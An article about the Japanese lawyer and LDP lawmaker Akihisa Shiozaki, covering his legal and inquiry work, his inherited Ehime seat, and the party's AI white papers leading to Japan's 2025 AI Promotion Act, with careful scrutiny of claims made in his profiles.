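# Akihisa Shiozaki: from lawyer to the Liberal Democratic Party's work on AI policy

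## Education, law and government work before parliament, 1976 to 2021

Akihisa Shiozaki (塩崎彰久, born 2 September 1976) is a Japanese lawyer and politician. Since 2021 he has represented Ehime 1st district, on the island of Shikoku, in the House of Representatives, the lower and more powerful house of the Diet, Japan's parliament. He belongs to the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the main ruling party, and became secretary-general of its teams on AI and on web3 (online services built on blockchains, such as crypto-assets), a role in which a lawmaker runs a team's work under its chair.

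Shiozaki's career matters for Japanese AI policy because of the AI team's work. In 2023 the team published a white paper of party proposals to the government, and in 2025 Japan passed its first law devoted to AI, the AI Promotion Act. According to *Akihisa Shiozaki*, a profile by the McCain Institute, an American policy institute that hosted him, he was the white paper's lead author and played a central part in both the law and the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 countries' 2023 talks on rules for AI. Hosts usually build such profiles from material the guest supplies, so these claims need independent support. The profile's account of his years before politics calls for the same caution. Other records thoroughly document his work on two private inquiries, into the Fukushima nuclear accident and Japan's response to COVID-19, but they barely cover his legal cases.

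### How the LDP makes policy

The LDP works out most of its policy in its Policy Research Council. By long custom, the cabinet shows its bills to the party before sending them to the Diet, so the council's members have a say while a bill can still change. The council has several headquarters, each responsible for one broad subject. A headquarters can set up project teams and subcommittees of lawmakers, who study one question, hear experts and write proposals. Shiozaki's teams belonged to the Headquarters for the Promotion of a Digital Society.

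The party's papers on COVID-19 followed this arrangement. The Liberal Democratic Party's *新型コロナウイルス感染症 再流行に備えた医療体制のガバナンス強化と危機管理動的オペレーションの提言* (2020), a June proposal on preparing the medical system for a second wave, lists the council, the coronavirus headquarters, the project team and the team's chair, Yoko Kamikawa, under its title. In September, a subcommittee under the same headquarters finished a broader paper on how Japan governs its response to epidemics, the Liberal Democratic Party's *感染症対策ガバナンス小委員会 提言* (2020). The subcommittee's members complained of an unclear chain of command, too few people with expert knowledge and poor use of information technology. They proposed, among other things, a fund for developing medicines against epidemics, and listed the next steps as changes in the law, followed by budget and staff.

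Papers like these have no legal force and go no further unless a minister or the prime minister takes them up, so lawmakers often finish by delivering their proposals in person. The LDP lawmaker Hanako Jimi has described how one group did this when it wanted a new government agency for children. The group first met on 2 February 2021, held seven hearings and ran an online survey that 17,458 people answered. On 1 April, Jimi took its proposals to Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga. Hers was a study group outside the council, but the council's teams also deliver their proposals this way. Jimi ran the group's secretariat jointly with another lawmaker, a job similar to the one Shiozaki later had in the AI team.

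### Family and education

Shiozaki comes from Matsuyama, the capital of Ehime, and is the third generation of his family in the Diet. His grandfather, Jun Shiozaki, held the old Ehime 1st seat until 1993. His father, Yasuhisa, who began his career at the Bank of Japan, won the seat that year, moved to the upper house in 1995 and returned to the lower house in 2000. He then held Ehime 1st until 2021, when Akihisa succeeded him.

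Shiozaki's father, Yasuhisa, was also deputy chairman of the party's Policy Research Council in 2003, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Chief Cabinet Secretary*, and its acting chairman in 2012, according to the World Economic Forum's *Yasuhisa Shiozaki*. He had earlier gained government experience working for his own father, Jun Shiozaki. RIETI's *塩崎 恭久 (SHIOZAKI, Yasuhisa)*, a short biography from a Japanese economic research institute, records that Yasuhisa was secretary to the head of the Economic Planning Agency in 1982 and to the head of the Management and Coordination Agency in 1990. Jun led both agencies at the time.

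Akihisa Shiozaki earned a law degree at the University of Tokyo, a master's degree in international policy at Stanford University and an MBA at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, where he was class president. The McCain Institute's profile and WebX's *Akihisa Shiozaki*, his speaker biography from a 2023 web3 conference, both list the degrees without years. In 2010 and 2011 he took part in the US-Japan Leadership Program, an exchange run by the United States-Japan Foundation.

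### The Prime Minister's Office, 2006 to 2007

Shiozaki took his first government job at the age of 30, under Shinzo Abe's first administration. Profiles from WebX and the McCain Institute describe him as a "senior policy advisor" in the Prime Minister's Office. But a biography written for a 2015 research project, on International House of Japan's *The Fukushima Nuclear Crisis as seen through the Yoshida Hearings*, gives the lower and more specific title of secretary to the Chief Cabinet Secretary.

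The Chief Cabinet Secretary coordinates the ministries on the prime minister's behalf and speaks for the government at daily press conferences. Yasuhisa Shiozaki held that office from 26 September 2006 to 27 August 2007. Akihisa was thus working for his father, as his father had worked for Jun, though the WebX and McCain Institute profiles do not mention this. The two titles probably describe one job, since the Chief Cabinet Secretary and his staff work in the prime minister's official building. "Secretary" is the safer title because it names the official he served. "Senior policy advisor" suggests that he advised the prime minister in his own right, and nothing else supports that.

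The year gave him experience that few lawyers his age had. According to WebX's profile, he knows government procedure and has long dealt with the media, both of which are useful in defending companies under investigation.

### Corporate crisis lawyer

Shiozaki practised at Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, a large Tokyo law firm. He was a partner by 2015 and remained one in December 2020, less than a year before his election. The Legal 500, a directory that assesses law firms, describes the firm's team in this field as a frequent participant in Japan's most prominent regulatory investigations and white-collar crime matters.

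WebX's profile describes Shiozaki's speciality as corporate crises that cross borders or have civil and criminal sides at the same time. Companies hire a crisis lawyer when they or a regulator have found a fraud or a dangerous defect. The company then tends to face several demands at once. Authorities in two or three countries ask for documents, customers or shareholders sue, prosecutors consider charges, and reporters want immediate comment. Opponents in one case can use what the company concedes in another. The lawyer therefore first has to establish what happened, usually by reviewing records and interviewing staff, and then advise the company on what to disclose, to whom and in what order.

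The matters listed in the profile fit the description. One is the investigation into manipulation of LIBOR and TIBOR, the London and Tokyo benchmark interest rates. Banks supplied the estimates used to calculate these rates, and traders had pushed for estimates that suited their own positions. Contracts all over the world referred to the rates, so regulators in several countries pursued the same banks. Another matter is a global recall by a Japanese maker of car parts. In such a recall, the company has to satisfy the safety authorities in every market where the cars were sold. A third is a theft of trade secrets in the semiconductor industry, which can lead to both a damages claim and a prosecution over the same documents. The profile also lists an investigation into currency manipulation and government inquiries into a global drug company in Japan. It doesn't name any of these clients, which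 is normal because lawyers are bound to secrecy, but this means outsiders can't check the list.

Only one of Shiozaki's legal cases can be followed in public sources. He represented the whistleblower Michael Woodford, former chief executive of the camera and medical-equipment maker Olympus, against the company. Carnegie Council's *Michael Woodford* recounts that Woodford, a Briton, joined a British subsidiary of Olympus in 1981, took charge of its European business in 2008 and became president of Olympus in 2011. The University of Sydney's *The Olympus scandal and corporate governance in Japan* (2012) dates his appointment as chief executive to 30 September 2011. He was the first non-Japanese person to hold the post. Woodford had been questioning large payments that Olympus had made in connection with takeovers. The company removed him two weeks after he became chief executive, and he took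 what he knew to the press. That November, Olympus admitted that it had concealed investment losses for years and had used the payments to cover them.

The dispute then moved to who should run the company. On 19 April 2012 Woodford announced in Tokyo that he would vote against part of the proposed new management at a special shareholders' meeting. Shareholders approved the new management. *Ex-Olympus CEO Woodford eyes legal action* (2012), from the photo agency ImageLink Global, reported that a day after his announcement he was talking about asking a Japanese court to annul the vote. He and Olympus settled out of court over his dismissal in June. Within nine months the affair had involved employment law, company law, an accounting fraud and a press campaign. This account of Shiozaki's part relies only on WebX's profile, which states that he represented Woodford but does not specify in which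 proceedings.

WebX and the McCain Institute both report that he was named Compliance/Investigations Lawyer of the Year at the 2017 Asian Legal Awards, hosted by the magazine *The American Lawyer*, though their profiles may well draw on the same text from his office. He was also vice chair of a Dai-ichi Tokyo Bar Association committee that deals with gangsters who interfere in ordinary business and private disputes. WebX calls the committee "Anti Yakuza"; its name in the 2015 biography is the more literal Civil Intervention Violence Committee.

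### The Fukushima and COVID-19 inquiries

Shiozaki's policy work before politics is much better documented than his cases. It began after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant on 11 March 2011. The Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation, a new think tank led by the journalist Yoichi Funabashi, a former editor-in-chief of the *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper, decided to investigate the accident without waiting for the state. Funabashi (2022) recalled in *Final Report by Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* that a working group started in the summer of 2011 and the commission released its report on 28 February 2012, after six months of work. According to Asia Pacific Initiative, as the foundation was later named, seven commissioners supervised while researchers, lawyers and journalists in the working group carried out the surveys, hearings, interviews and data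 analysis. Shiozaki belonged to the working group for Part 2 of the report and was also the foundation's auditor.

Three other bodies were investigating the same accident. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of all four inquiries, found that the people who launched them distrusted one another and expected the rival reports to be biased, which influenced their choice of members and methods. A private commission could offer independence but had no power to compel testimony.

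Shiozaki returned to the subject in 2014, when the government released its interviews with Masao Yoshida, the plant's late superintendent. He and three other former members of the working group re-examined the crisis using this testimony, under headings such as command, logistics and leadership. In February 2015 they asked about 20 students at Keio University what they would have decided had they been in charge. The resulting book came out that August. Its second part is the four members' review of the years since the first report.

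The COVID-19 inquiry gave Shiozaki a much larger role. In *新型コロナアドバイザリーボード。専門家たちは最後に何を語ったか*, a 2024 essay about the health ministry's scientific advisers, he recalls following the news in early 2020 while looking after children whose school had suddenly closed. He writes that, worried by the spread of the disease, he set up a private inquiry with Funabashi and others and became its joint chief examiner. Asia Pacific Initiative's *List of members of the Working Group* (2025) confirms his position, listing Funabashi as programme director and Shiozaki and the pediatrician Mitsuyoshi Urashima as the two chief examiners. Only Shiozaki's essay indicates that the inquiry was partly his idea.

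The inquiry covered the first half of 2020. The think tank launched it on 30 July and had a report in October. According to Asia Pacific Initiative's *The Independent Investigation Commission on the Japanese Government’s Response to COVID-19*, the inquiry's 19 experts held 102 interviews with 84 officials and specialists, including Abe, who had just stepped down as prime minister, and his successor, Suga. A central question was how to assess the "Japan model", Abe's phrase for having kept infections and deaths low. An account in The Japan Times (2021) described the test as whether the country had contained the virus and steadied its economy at the same time.

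The list of members names Shiozaki as a contributor to the opening chapter on the Japan model, two chapters on the government's response, two on good practice and problems, and all of the conclusion and recommendations. Each of these had at least one other contributor, so none can be read as his view alone. Six more lawyers from Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu took part, most of them specialists in crisis management, so the inquiry was in effect using a corporate investigations team to examine the cabinet.

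Shiozaki's ties to the ruling party raise a question about the inquiry's independence. He had worked in Abe's first administration, and his father, health minister from 2014 to 2017, still sat in parliament for the party. The inquiry's leaders nevertheless criticised the government. At the press conference on 8 October 2020 its chair, the industrialist Yoshimitsu Kobayashi, said that the pandemic had exposed Japan's weaknesses, according to the science news site 客観日本's *新型肺炎「日本の弱点露呈 民間調査会が政府の対応検証」* (2020). Kobayashi named three areas for reform and put digital transformation first, with online medical care and remote teaching as examples. Shiozaki entered parliament a year later and soon began working on digital policy, but the ranking was Kobayashi's and is weak evidence of Shiozaki's own priorities.

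That same morning Kobayashi had handed the report to Suga at the prime minister's office, much as LDP lawmakers deliver theirs. The LDP subcommittee's paper on epidemics was five weeks old by then and dealt with some of the same failings, including the neglect of information technology. The lawmakers who wrote it could press in the Diet for the new laws and budgets they wanted, while Shiozaki and his colleagues had to rely on persuasion. On 4 December 2020, still a partner at his firm, he presented their findings to an online forum of executives and officials. Asia Pacific Initiative's *East Asian response to COVID-19* records the event.

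## Election for Ehime and the first AI white paper, 2021 to 2023

In June 2021, six months after Shiozaki presented the COVID-19 inquiry's findings, his father, Yasuhisa Shiozaki, announced that he would not stand at the next general election. Yasuhisa had won Ehime 1st in seven general elections in a row. When a seat falls vacant, the LDP's prefectural organisation normally proposes a successor and party headquarters endorses the choice. Akihisa, a 45-year-old lawyer who had never held elected office, stood as the party's candidate that October.

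### Three elections and an inherited seat

Shiozaki has taken more than half the vote at each of his three elections.

| Election | Shiozaki (LDP) | Main opponent | Other candidates | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 119,633 (60.8%) | Toshiro Tomochika, Constitutional Democratic Party: 77,091 (39.2%) | None | 52.1% |
| 2024 | 105,498 (54.0%) | Tomoe Ishii, Democratic Party for the People: 48,393 (24.8%) | Constitutional Democratic Party 16.3%, Communist Party 4.9% | 47.6% |
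| 2026 | 127,770 (60.4%) | Tomoe Ishii, Democratic Party for the People: 46,245 (21.9%) | Sanseito 11.3%, Communist Party 6.5% | 52.4% |

His weakest result came in 2024, when the LDP and its coalition partner lost their majority in the lower house, but he still won more than half the votes in his district. Ishii lost the district that year but entered parliament through Shikoku's regional list, since Japanese candidates can stand in both at once. The district had about 385,000 registered voters in 2021 and about 420,000 in 2024, after a change of boundaries, so the percentages are easier to compare than the vote totals.

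Critics of inherited seats object that heirs win with advantages they did not earn. Shigeru Tamura's *世襲政治の研究*, a study of hereditary politics from Junichiro Koizumi's years as prime minister, explains the objection with three words Japanese politicians use for what a candidate needs: *jiban* (an organisation of local supporters), *kanban* (a well-known name) and *kaban* (literally a bag, meaning campaign money). An heir can take over two or all three from a parent, while an equally able outsider has to build them from nothing. Miwa, Kasuya and Ono (2022), in *Voters' Perceptions and Evaluations of Dynastic Politics in Japan*, cite a ranking that puts Japan fourth among democracies for its number of dynastic politicians. Family ties can also embarrass candidates. In February 2023, Nobuchiyo Kishi, who was about to run for his father's seat, had to take down a family tree (East Asia Forum,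 *Hereditary politicians remain dominant in Japan*, 2023).

Shiozaki's first election result fits the objection well. His father, Yasuhisa, had won 64.8% of the vote in 2017, and the son, a newcomer, won only four points less. His English-language profiles do not mention his father. A supporter could fairly answer that he had a long career outside politics, and that the seat is less safe than it looks, since Yasuhisa held it by only 2,768 votes in 2009. But the son's one government job had been in his father's office, and the family name probably helped him most when the party chose its candidate.

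### Web3 and the project team's method

Shiozaki's first digital policy work in the party was on web3. In March 2022, five months after his election, the LDP published a white paper on non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are blockchain records that each represent one particular item, such as a digital picture. The party then widened its work from NFTs to web3 as a whole, under a project team in its Digital Society headquarters. Masaaki Taira, a more senior member of the lower house, chaired the team, and Shiozaki became its secretary-general.

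The chair is responsible for a team's conclusions and presents them to the party and the government. The secretary-general usually finds speakers, deals with the ministries and turns what members have heard into a text they can all accept. Shiozaki had done similar work as joint chief examiner of the COVID-19 inquiry, but a party team, unlike the inquiry, could expect ministries to send officials on request.

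According to a confidential draft of the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), dated 30 March, the party's Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AI began on 3 February 2023 with Taira as chair, about nine weeks after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. The LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) states that the team had recognised the power of generative AI since late autumn 2022, when people first began to talk about ChatGPT. Individual members may have done so, but the team did not exist until February 2023.

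By July 2023 Shiozaki was secretary-general of both teams, according to his WebX profile from that month. The most likely explanation is that Taira, who chaired both, continued an existing working partnership. The draft AI white paper names no lawmaker except Taira.

The team held seven hearings in seven weeks. At the first, officials from the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency described existing policy, and the lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe spoke about AI policy in Japan and abroad. Two weeks later, Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, told the members that AI was likely to affect nearly all white-collar work. The team later heard from Joichi Ito of the Chiba Institute of Technology, the heads of Sony's computer science laboratory and of the AI company Preferred Networks, Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary, and the chief operating officer of Stability AI, which makes image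 generators. Most of the speakers built, sold or advised on AI. The list includes no trade union, consumer group or artists' association, although the team later made proposals about jobs and copyright.

Five outsiders formed a working group that helped the lawmakers organise the issues and write the text. Four were lawyers: Sanbe, Atsushi Okada, Keiji Tonomura and Masaharu Koyano, who ran the group's secretariat. The fifth, Takuya Kudo, came from the consulting firm McKinsey. Tonomura practised at Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, Shiozaki's old firm. Shiozaki may well have brought him in, though the firm is large enough that the team could have known of it anyway. With the group's help, the team had a full draft eight weeks after its first meeting.

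### The white paper of April 2023

The finished paper has five parts. The team also summarized them in English for foreign readers in the LDP's *The AI White Paper* (2023).

The first part deals with national strategy. The government had issued an AI strategy in 2019 and updated it every year until 2022, but for 2023 it planned only a chapter in a wider innovation plan. The team thought this was far too little. It pointed out that Japan ranked 29th of 63 countries in digital competitiveness, and that 21% of Japanese companies had adopted AI, compared with 44% of American ones. The United States planned to spend $2.6 billion on computing power and data for AI, and Britain £900 million on computing. The team asked for a new strategy and for a "command tower", a Japanese political term for one body that directs policy across ministries.

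The second part covers development capacity. Most of the experts the team consulted agreed that Japan could not soon build a competitive foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT) from its own resources alone. The team therefore recommended that Japanese companies build products on foreign models and learn from doing so, while the state kept investing in the basic skills needed to make models at home.

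The team also wanted the government to offer more Japanese data to model developers at home and abroad, since foreign image generators drew Japanese subjects badly because they had learned from too little of it. The team proposed shared computing facilities, citing a cloud service run by a national research institute as an example. Few Japanese companies or universities could pay for a large training run by themselves, and developers usually need several attempts.

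In the third part, the team urged ministries to begin pilot projects immediately. It suggested using AI for modest office tasks, such as drafting ministers' answers to questions in the Diet, helping to prepare legislation, analysing statistics, writing minutes, checking application forms for gaps and answering citizens' questions about rules. The team also asked for a group of specialists inside the government to help ministries adopt AI, and for looser conditions in the special zones where cities test new services.

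The fourth part covers private companies and is the least specific of the five. The team recommended a quick study of how foundation models would affect each industry, support for small firms moving to cloud computing, retraining for workers, and a chief digital officer in every company above an unspecified size.

### What the paper proposed on regulation

The fifth part has drawn the most interest since, because Japan later passed an AI law. Since 2019 the government had relied on soft law, meaning guidelines that firms follow voluntarily, and had left binding rules to existing statutes in fields such as medicine and transport. The team doubted that this could last, because AI services crossed borders, most of the leading models came from the West, and the European Union and the United States were working towards compatible rules. The team argued that if Japan deliberately chose an entirely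 different framework, the risks, including an isolated Japanese market, would in time outweigh the benefits.

The draft sorts the dangers that foreign governments were discussing into three groups. The first is harm to human rights, health or safety, for example through state surveillance or systems that exploit children. The second is harm to national security, such as cyberattacks, military use and the loss of data or technology abroad. The third is improper interference in democracy, such as deepfakes of politicians or large numbers of machine-written comments on a bill.

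The team proposed that the government study the rules under discussion in the EU, the United States, China and elsewhere, and then concretely consider the areas where measures, "including legal regulation", seemed necessary. The team gave serious human rights violations, national security and interference in the democratic process as examples. It also proposed that the government take an active part in making international rules, including at that year's G7 summit, which Japan was to chair.

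The team asked the government to consider binding rules, which was a change for a ruling party whose governments had avoided them. It did not ask for an AI bill, a regulator, penalties or duties on the developers of particular models.

The rest of the fifth part mostly argues for lighter regulation instead. The team wanted faster procedures for companies seeking relief from existing rules, and an end to laws that require paper documents or in-person inspections where a machine could do the work. It favoured guidelines on generative AI and copyright, and on whether pupils may use language models at school. It also warned that statutes alone could not keep up with such a fast-moving technology. The LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), the Japanese summary of the finished paper, repeats the draft's proposals on regulation almost word for word.

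### Sam Altman's visit

On 10 April 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo. Arab News' *OpenAI CEO considers opening office as Japan govt eyes adoption* (2023) reported that the two discussed the merits and risks of AI, and that Altman was considering opening an office in Japan. Altman also spoke that day to the LDP's AI team about uses of ChatGPT and similar systems. His name comes first in the list of 33 sessions in the team's 2024 white paper.

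The list gives the speakers and their subjects but not the lawmakers present. The secretary-general would ordinarily arrange and run such a session, so Shiozaki very probably helped with this one. The list does not show that he negotiated Altman's visit or took part in the meeting with Kishida.

Altman did not noticeably change the team's position on regulation either. The draft was already eleven days old when he came, and the team kept its proposals on regulation. But the visit did show that a party team barely two months old could get a meeting with the head of the world's most closely watched AI company, on the same day he met the prime minister.

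### Submission to Kishida and the government's response

Taira's two teams delivered their white papers on AI and web3 to Kishida at his official residence on 9 May 2023. *AI web3 White Paper* (nishio, 2023) reproduces the party's announcement in machine translation. The announcement lists Taira as chair of both teams and Takuya Hirai as head of the Digital Society headquarters. Taira also announced that the party's Policy Research Council had approved the two papers, which made them LDP policy.

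The government quickly set up an AI Strategy Council of outside experts and an AI Strategy Team of officials that year. Together they closely resembled the command tower that the lawmakers wanted. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), the team's job was to turn the council's views into policy, and copyright was among the first problems it took up. By December ministries had agreed a common policy on their own use of generative AI, and schools had guidelines. The government had also begun to secure computing power and training data.

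In December 2023, LDP lawmakers wrote in a set of urgent proposals, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言*, that their white paper was one of the things that had prompted the government to speed up. In April 2024 the team went further, calling the white paper the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI and writing that the government had carried out most of its proposals.

The dates support the more cautious version. On 11 May, two days after the submission, the Cabinet Office was already briefing the lawmakers on the AI Strategy Council. Officials did not design the council in those two days, but they may have worked from the April text or from what they had heard at the team's meetings, which the Cabinet Office had attended from the first one. They may also have been planning it anyway, because ChatGPT was putting governments in rich countries under the same pressure. What followed matches the proposals closely enough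 to suggest real influence, but a government would probably have needed many of them, such as school guidelines, in 2023 even without a white paper.

### Was Shiozaki the "lead author"?

The McCain Institute's profile calls Shiozaki the lead author of the 2023 white paper, but the paper is credited to the project team as a whole. In the draft, the lawmakers thank the five outsiders for extensive help with the writing and name Taira as the team's chair. Taira published the draft and the summaries on his website.

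Shiozaki may still have written more of the paper than any other member of parliament. Drafting is a normal part of a secretary-general's job, and he was a lawyer who had helped to write two long public reports. But the evidence for this is his post rather than a record of who wrote what. Calling him the "lead author" also leaves out the chair, who was responsible for the paper, and the lawyers who helped to write it.

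His own publicity at the time was more modest. His WebX profile, from three months after the paper appeared, lists his two posts but does not say he wrote the paper. At the conference, he discussed web3 and AI on stage with Marc Mathieu of the software company Salesforce. The organisers' summary of the session gives his view that Japan has to master both technologies to lead the world in innovation, but it does not mention the white paper. The stronger wording comes from a profile that also covers the AI Promotion Act, so it was written in 2025 or later. It would be safer to describe him as the lawmaker who ran the team's work under Taira.

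### The Hiroshima AI Process

The profile also says that Shiozaki played a central role in the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, but there is much less evidence for this than for its other claim about that year. Kishida proposed the process while Japan chaired the G7, and it is named after the city where the leaders met that May. By December the G7 had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Each country could enforce them by law or rely on voluntary action, and Japan chose guidelines.

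The white paper had urged the government to use the G7 in this way, so the party team can claim to have argued for the right approach, though others did too. The G7's digital ministers had already discussed AI and issued a declaration by the time the team heard about it on 11 May.

After that the team mainly followed the talks from outside. According to its list of sessions, ministries briefed it on 25 May about the Hiroshima summit, on 18 July about plans for the process, on 8 November about progress and on 7 December about the digital ministers' results. Such briefings let lawmakers object or suggest changes, and ministries take a ruling party's views seriously. But the officials who gave the briefings, chiefly from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, did the negotiating.

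Shiozaki does not appear among the government's AI coordinators either. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略チーム* (2023), which lists the AI Strategy Team's members as of that July, names Hideki Murai, an adviser to the prime minister, as its head, with 13 officials under him, including one from the foreign ministry's office for the international digital economy. In September, while the G7 talks were still under way, Shiozaki took up a junior post at the health ministry. He may have advised Kishida or the negotiators privately, but the public documents from 2023 show him as a member of the party team that called for international rules and then heard how the talks were going.

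## The health ministry, the draft AI law and the AI Promotion Act, 2023 to 2025

On 15 September 2023, the Kishida government named Shiozaki parliamentary vice-minister at the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. A parliamentary vice-minister is a Diet member who holds a junior political post in a ministry, below the minister and the state ministers. Vice-ministers help the minister with particular policies and can answer for the ministry in Diet committees.

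Shiozaki still held the post in June 2024. His term probably ended that autumn, after about a year, because parliamentary vice-ministers lose their jobs when the cabinet resigns, and Kishida's cabinet resigned on 1 October. The next government's appointments date from 3 October, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *List of Parliamentary Vice-Ministers* (2024). By September 2025, two other lawmakers held the health ministry's parliamentary vice-minister posts, according to the ministry's list of senior staff.

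In July 2023 he was secretary-general of the party's AI and web3 teams. LDP lawmakers normally give up such posts when they join the government, because the teams advise it from outside, so he probably left both that September. The AI team did its most ambitious work on regulation while he was at the ministry. He could return to party work after he left.

### Health start-ups and medical AI

Shiozaki's own work on AI in this period was narrower. On 5 February 2024 the health ministry set up a project team on health-care start-ups, which he led. The team published 25 proposals in a white paper that June. Japan had been producing only about 50 health start-ups a year since 2019, and none had reached a value of a billion dollars.

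The team worked much as the party's AI team had. Founders, investors, doctors and lawyers drafted the proposals and discussed them with ministries. They interviewed more than 70 experts and collected about 120 suggestions through an online "idea box". One outside member, Kensuke Suzuki, was a partner at Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, Shiozaki's old law firm.

One of the team's four task forces covered medical data and AI. It wanted the ministry to identify, by March 2025, the rules that caused the most trouble for developers of medical AI, and to explain how those rules applied. It also wanted patients to be able to link a health app to their records on the government's Mynaportal website with one login, instead of proving their identity at every transfer. Another task force proposed easier licensing for companies that sell software as a medical device. The ministry checked progress at a follow-up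 meeting in January 2025.

These proposals concern only the use of AI in health, and mostly clarify or loosen existing rules. They are good evidence of Shiozaki's interest in the subject, but have little to do with the general AI law that others were drafting at the time.

### The February 2024 draft

Five volunteers from the AI team's working group presented that draft to the team on 16 February 2024. Three of them, Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada and Masaharu Koyano, were lawyers who had helped with the 2023 white paper. The other two were the lawyer Hayato Maruta and Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University. The five provisionally titled the draft the Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI.

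The volunteers wanted binding rules for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models. The EU, the United States and China were moving in that direction, while Japan still relied mainly on guidelines. In their draft, they described two ways Japan could suffer without such rules. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a service in Japan, and the Japanese government knows nothing about the model's training data or security. In the other, something goes wrong with an American or European model, and the developer deals first with the authorities that have legal powers over it, so the Japanese government learns the details late.

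Under the draft, the government would designate the developers of foundation models above a certain scale and with certain purposes. The draft did not set a threshold, but suggested looking at the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data and whether the model was for general use. It also left open whether developers would have to notify the government first, and whether the law should cover only models used in services offered in Japan. It was not meant to cover small models or start-ups, according to a law firm's newsletter, Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024).

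A designated developer would have seven duties:

- test the safety of AI in especially risky areas, using both its own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with other companies and the government
- invest in cybersecurity to protect unpublished model weights, the learned values that a thief would need to run the model
- help third parties to find and report weaknesses
- tell users when they are dealing with generative AI
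- publish what its AI can and cannot do
- promote research into the risks AI poses to society

These came from eight voluntary commitments that 15 AI companies had made to the US government in 2023. Only a promise to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges was left out.

The law would state the duties in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards, such as how often to test a model. Lawyers call this co-regulation, and Japan already used it for large online platforms.

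Developers would report regularly to the government or to a body such as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which Japan set up that month to work on evaluating AI safety. The government would review the reports, publish its assessment and, in some cases, ask for corrections. If a developer neglected its duties or an incident occurred, officials could demand information and inspect the company's premises. A developer that broke its reporting duty or disobeyed an order could face fines or criminal penalties, with the amounts to be decided later.

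Shiozaki was not one of the draft's five authors, and he was at the health ministry when they presented their work. His links to the draft are indirect. He had been the AI team's secretary-general in 2023, when three of the authors were already helping it, and Tonomura came from his old firm. He may also have discussed the draft with them privately.

### The April 2024 white paper

The AI team adopted a weaker form of the volunteers' idea in its second white paper, published on 11 April 2024. The team wanted Japan to become the most "AI-friendly" country in the world. It proposed relying first on soft law and keeping hard law (binding statutes) to the minimum necessary. Companies would assess and reduce their own risks under general guidelines for AI businesses, which the government was about to issue. For models with extremely large risks, the team asked the government to create a minimal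 legal framework that took account of the volunteers' draft.

The team argued that rigid rules would always lag behind such a varied and fast-moving technology, but also thought that developers could not keep everything secret when public safety was at stake. It noted experts' warnings that people might one day lose control of AI. The Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had spoken to the team about advanced AI five weeks earlier.

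The lawmakers printed an outline of the draft in an annex but did not commit to its duties or penalties, leaving the government to decide which developers a law should cover and what it should require. They asked ministries to consider whether existing laws needed changing in medicine, finance and self-driving vehicles, where an error could do great harm. They also wanted more money and specialists for AISI so that it could develop safety tests and study outside audits.

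### Why the government chose a lighter law

For a few months the government seemed to be heading the same way. In May 2024 its AI Strategy Team also recommended new rules for large foundation models, as Hiroki Habuka of the American think tank CSIS wrote in *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (2025). In July the government set up a group of outside experts to study what form a law might take. When the group first met in early August, Kishida said that any new legislation would be friendly to innovation and business, according to Japan Up Close (2024), a website on Japanese affairs.

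Yutaka Matsuo, the AI researcher who had spoken to the LDP's team in 2023, chaired the study group. Tonomura and Ikegai were members, and Okada sat on the AI Strategy Council above it, so three of the five people who wrote the draft took part in the official discussions. The group heard from 15 researchers, companies and other bodies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. Its interim report of 4 February 2025 recommended a law but abandoned most of the volunteers' approach.

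The group accepted that penalties make rules easier to enforce. But a law with penalties has to define exactly what it forbids, which takes time, and it can hold back the industry it covers. The members also worried that Japanese companies, which generally take care to obey the law, would drop useful research for fear of breaking new rules. They thought a law could influence companies simply by stating their responsibilities, and that the state should impose binding restrictions only where it could not expect voluntary efforts to work.

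They also doubted that a model's size was a good guide to its danger, because developers had begun to make small models that performed well. This was a direct objection to the draft, which used scale as one of its main tests for designation.

The group also argued that Japan already had laws for most of the harms AI could cause. It matched existing laws to a list of risks ranging from voice-cloning fraud to self-driving car accidents. It found no law for one of them, the risk that humans might lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people.

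Habuka also cites three political factors. Donald Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, many Europeans feared that their own AI law went too far, and the LDP had lost its lower-house majority in October 2024, which made an ambitious bill harder to pass. The repeal came too late to explain the study group's choice, because the members were already discussing a draft of their report on 26 December, but they could expect it because Trump had promised it during his campaign.

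### What the AI Promotion Act does

The cabinet approved the bill and sent it to the Diet on 28 February 2025, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025). In its outline of the bill, the government argued that Japan was falling behind and that many people were uneasy about AI. Private investment in AI in 2023 was about $0.7 billion in Japan, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. In Japan, 9% of people used generative AI, compared with 46% of Americans. In another survey, 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules made AI safe to use, and 77% thought AI needed regulation.

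The Diet passed the bill on 28 May, and most of it took effect on 4 June. The AI Promotion Act's full title, in Japanese Law Translation's English version (2025), refers to the research, development and use of AI-related technology. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* classes the Act as a "fundamental law", a type of Japanese statute that sets principles and policy direction without detailed rules for companies.

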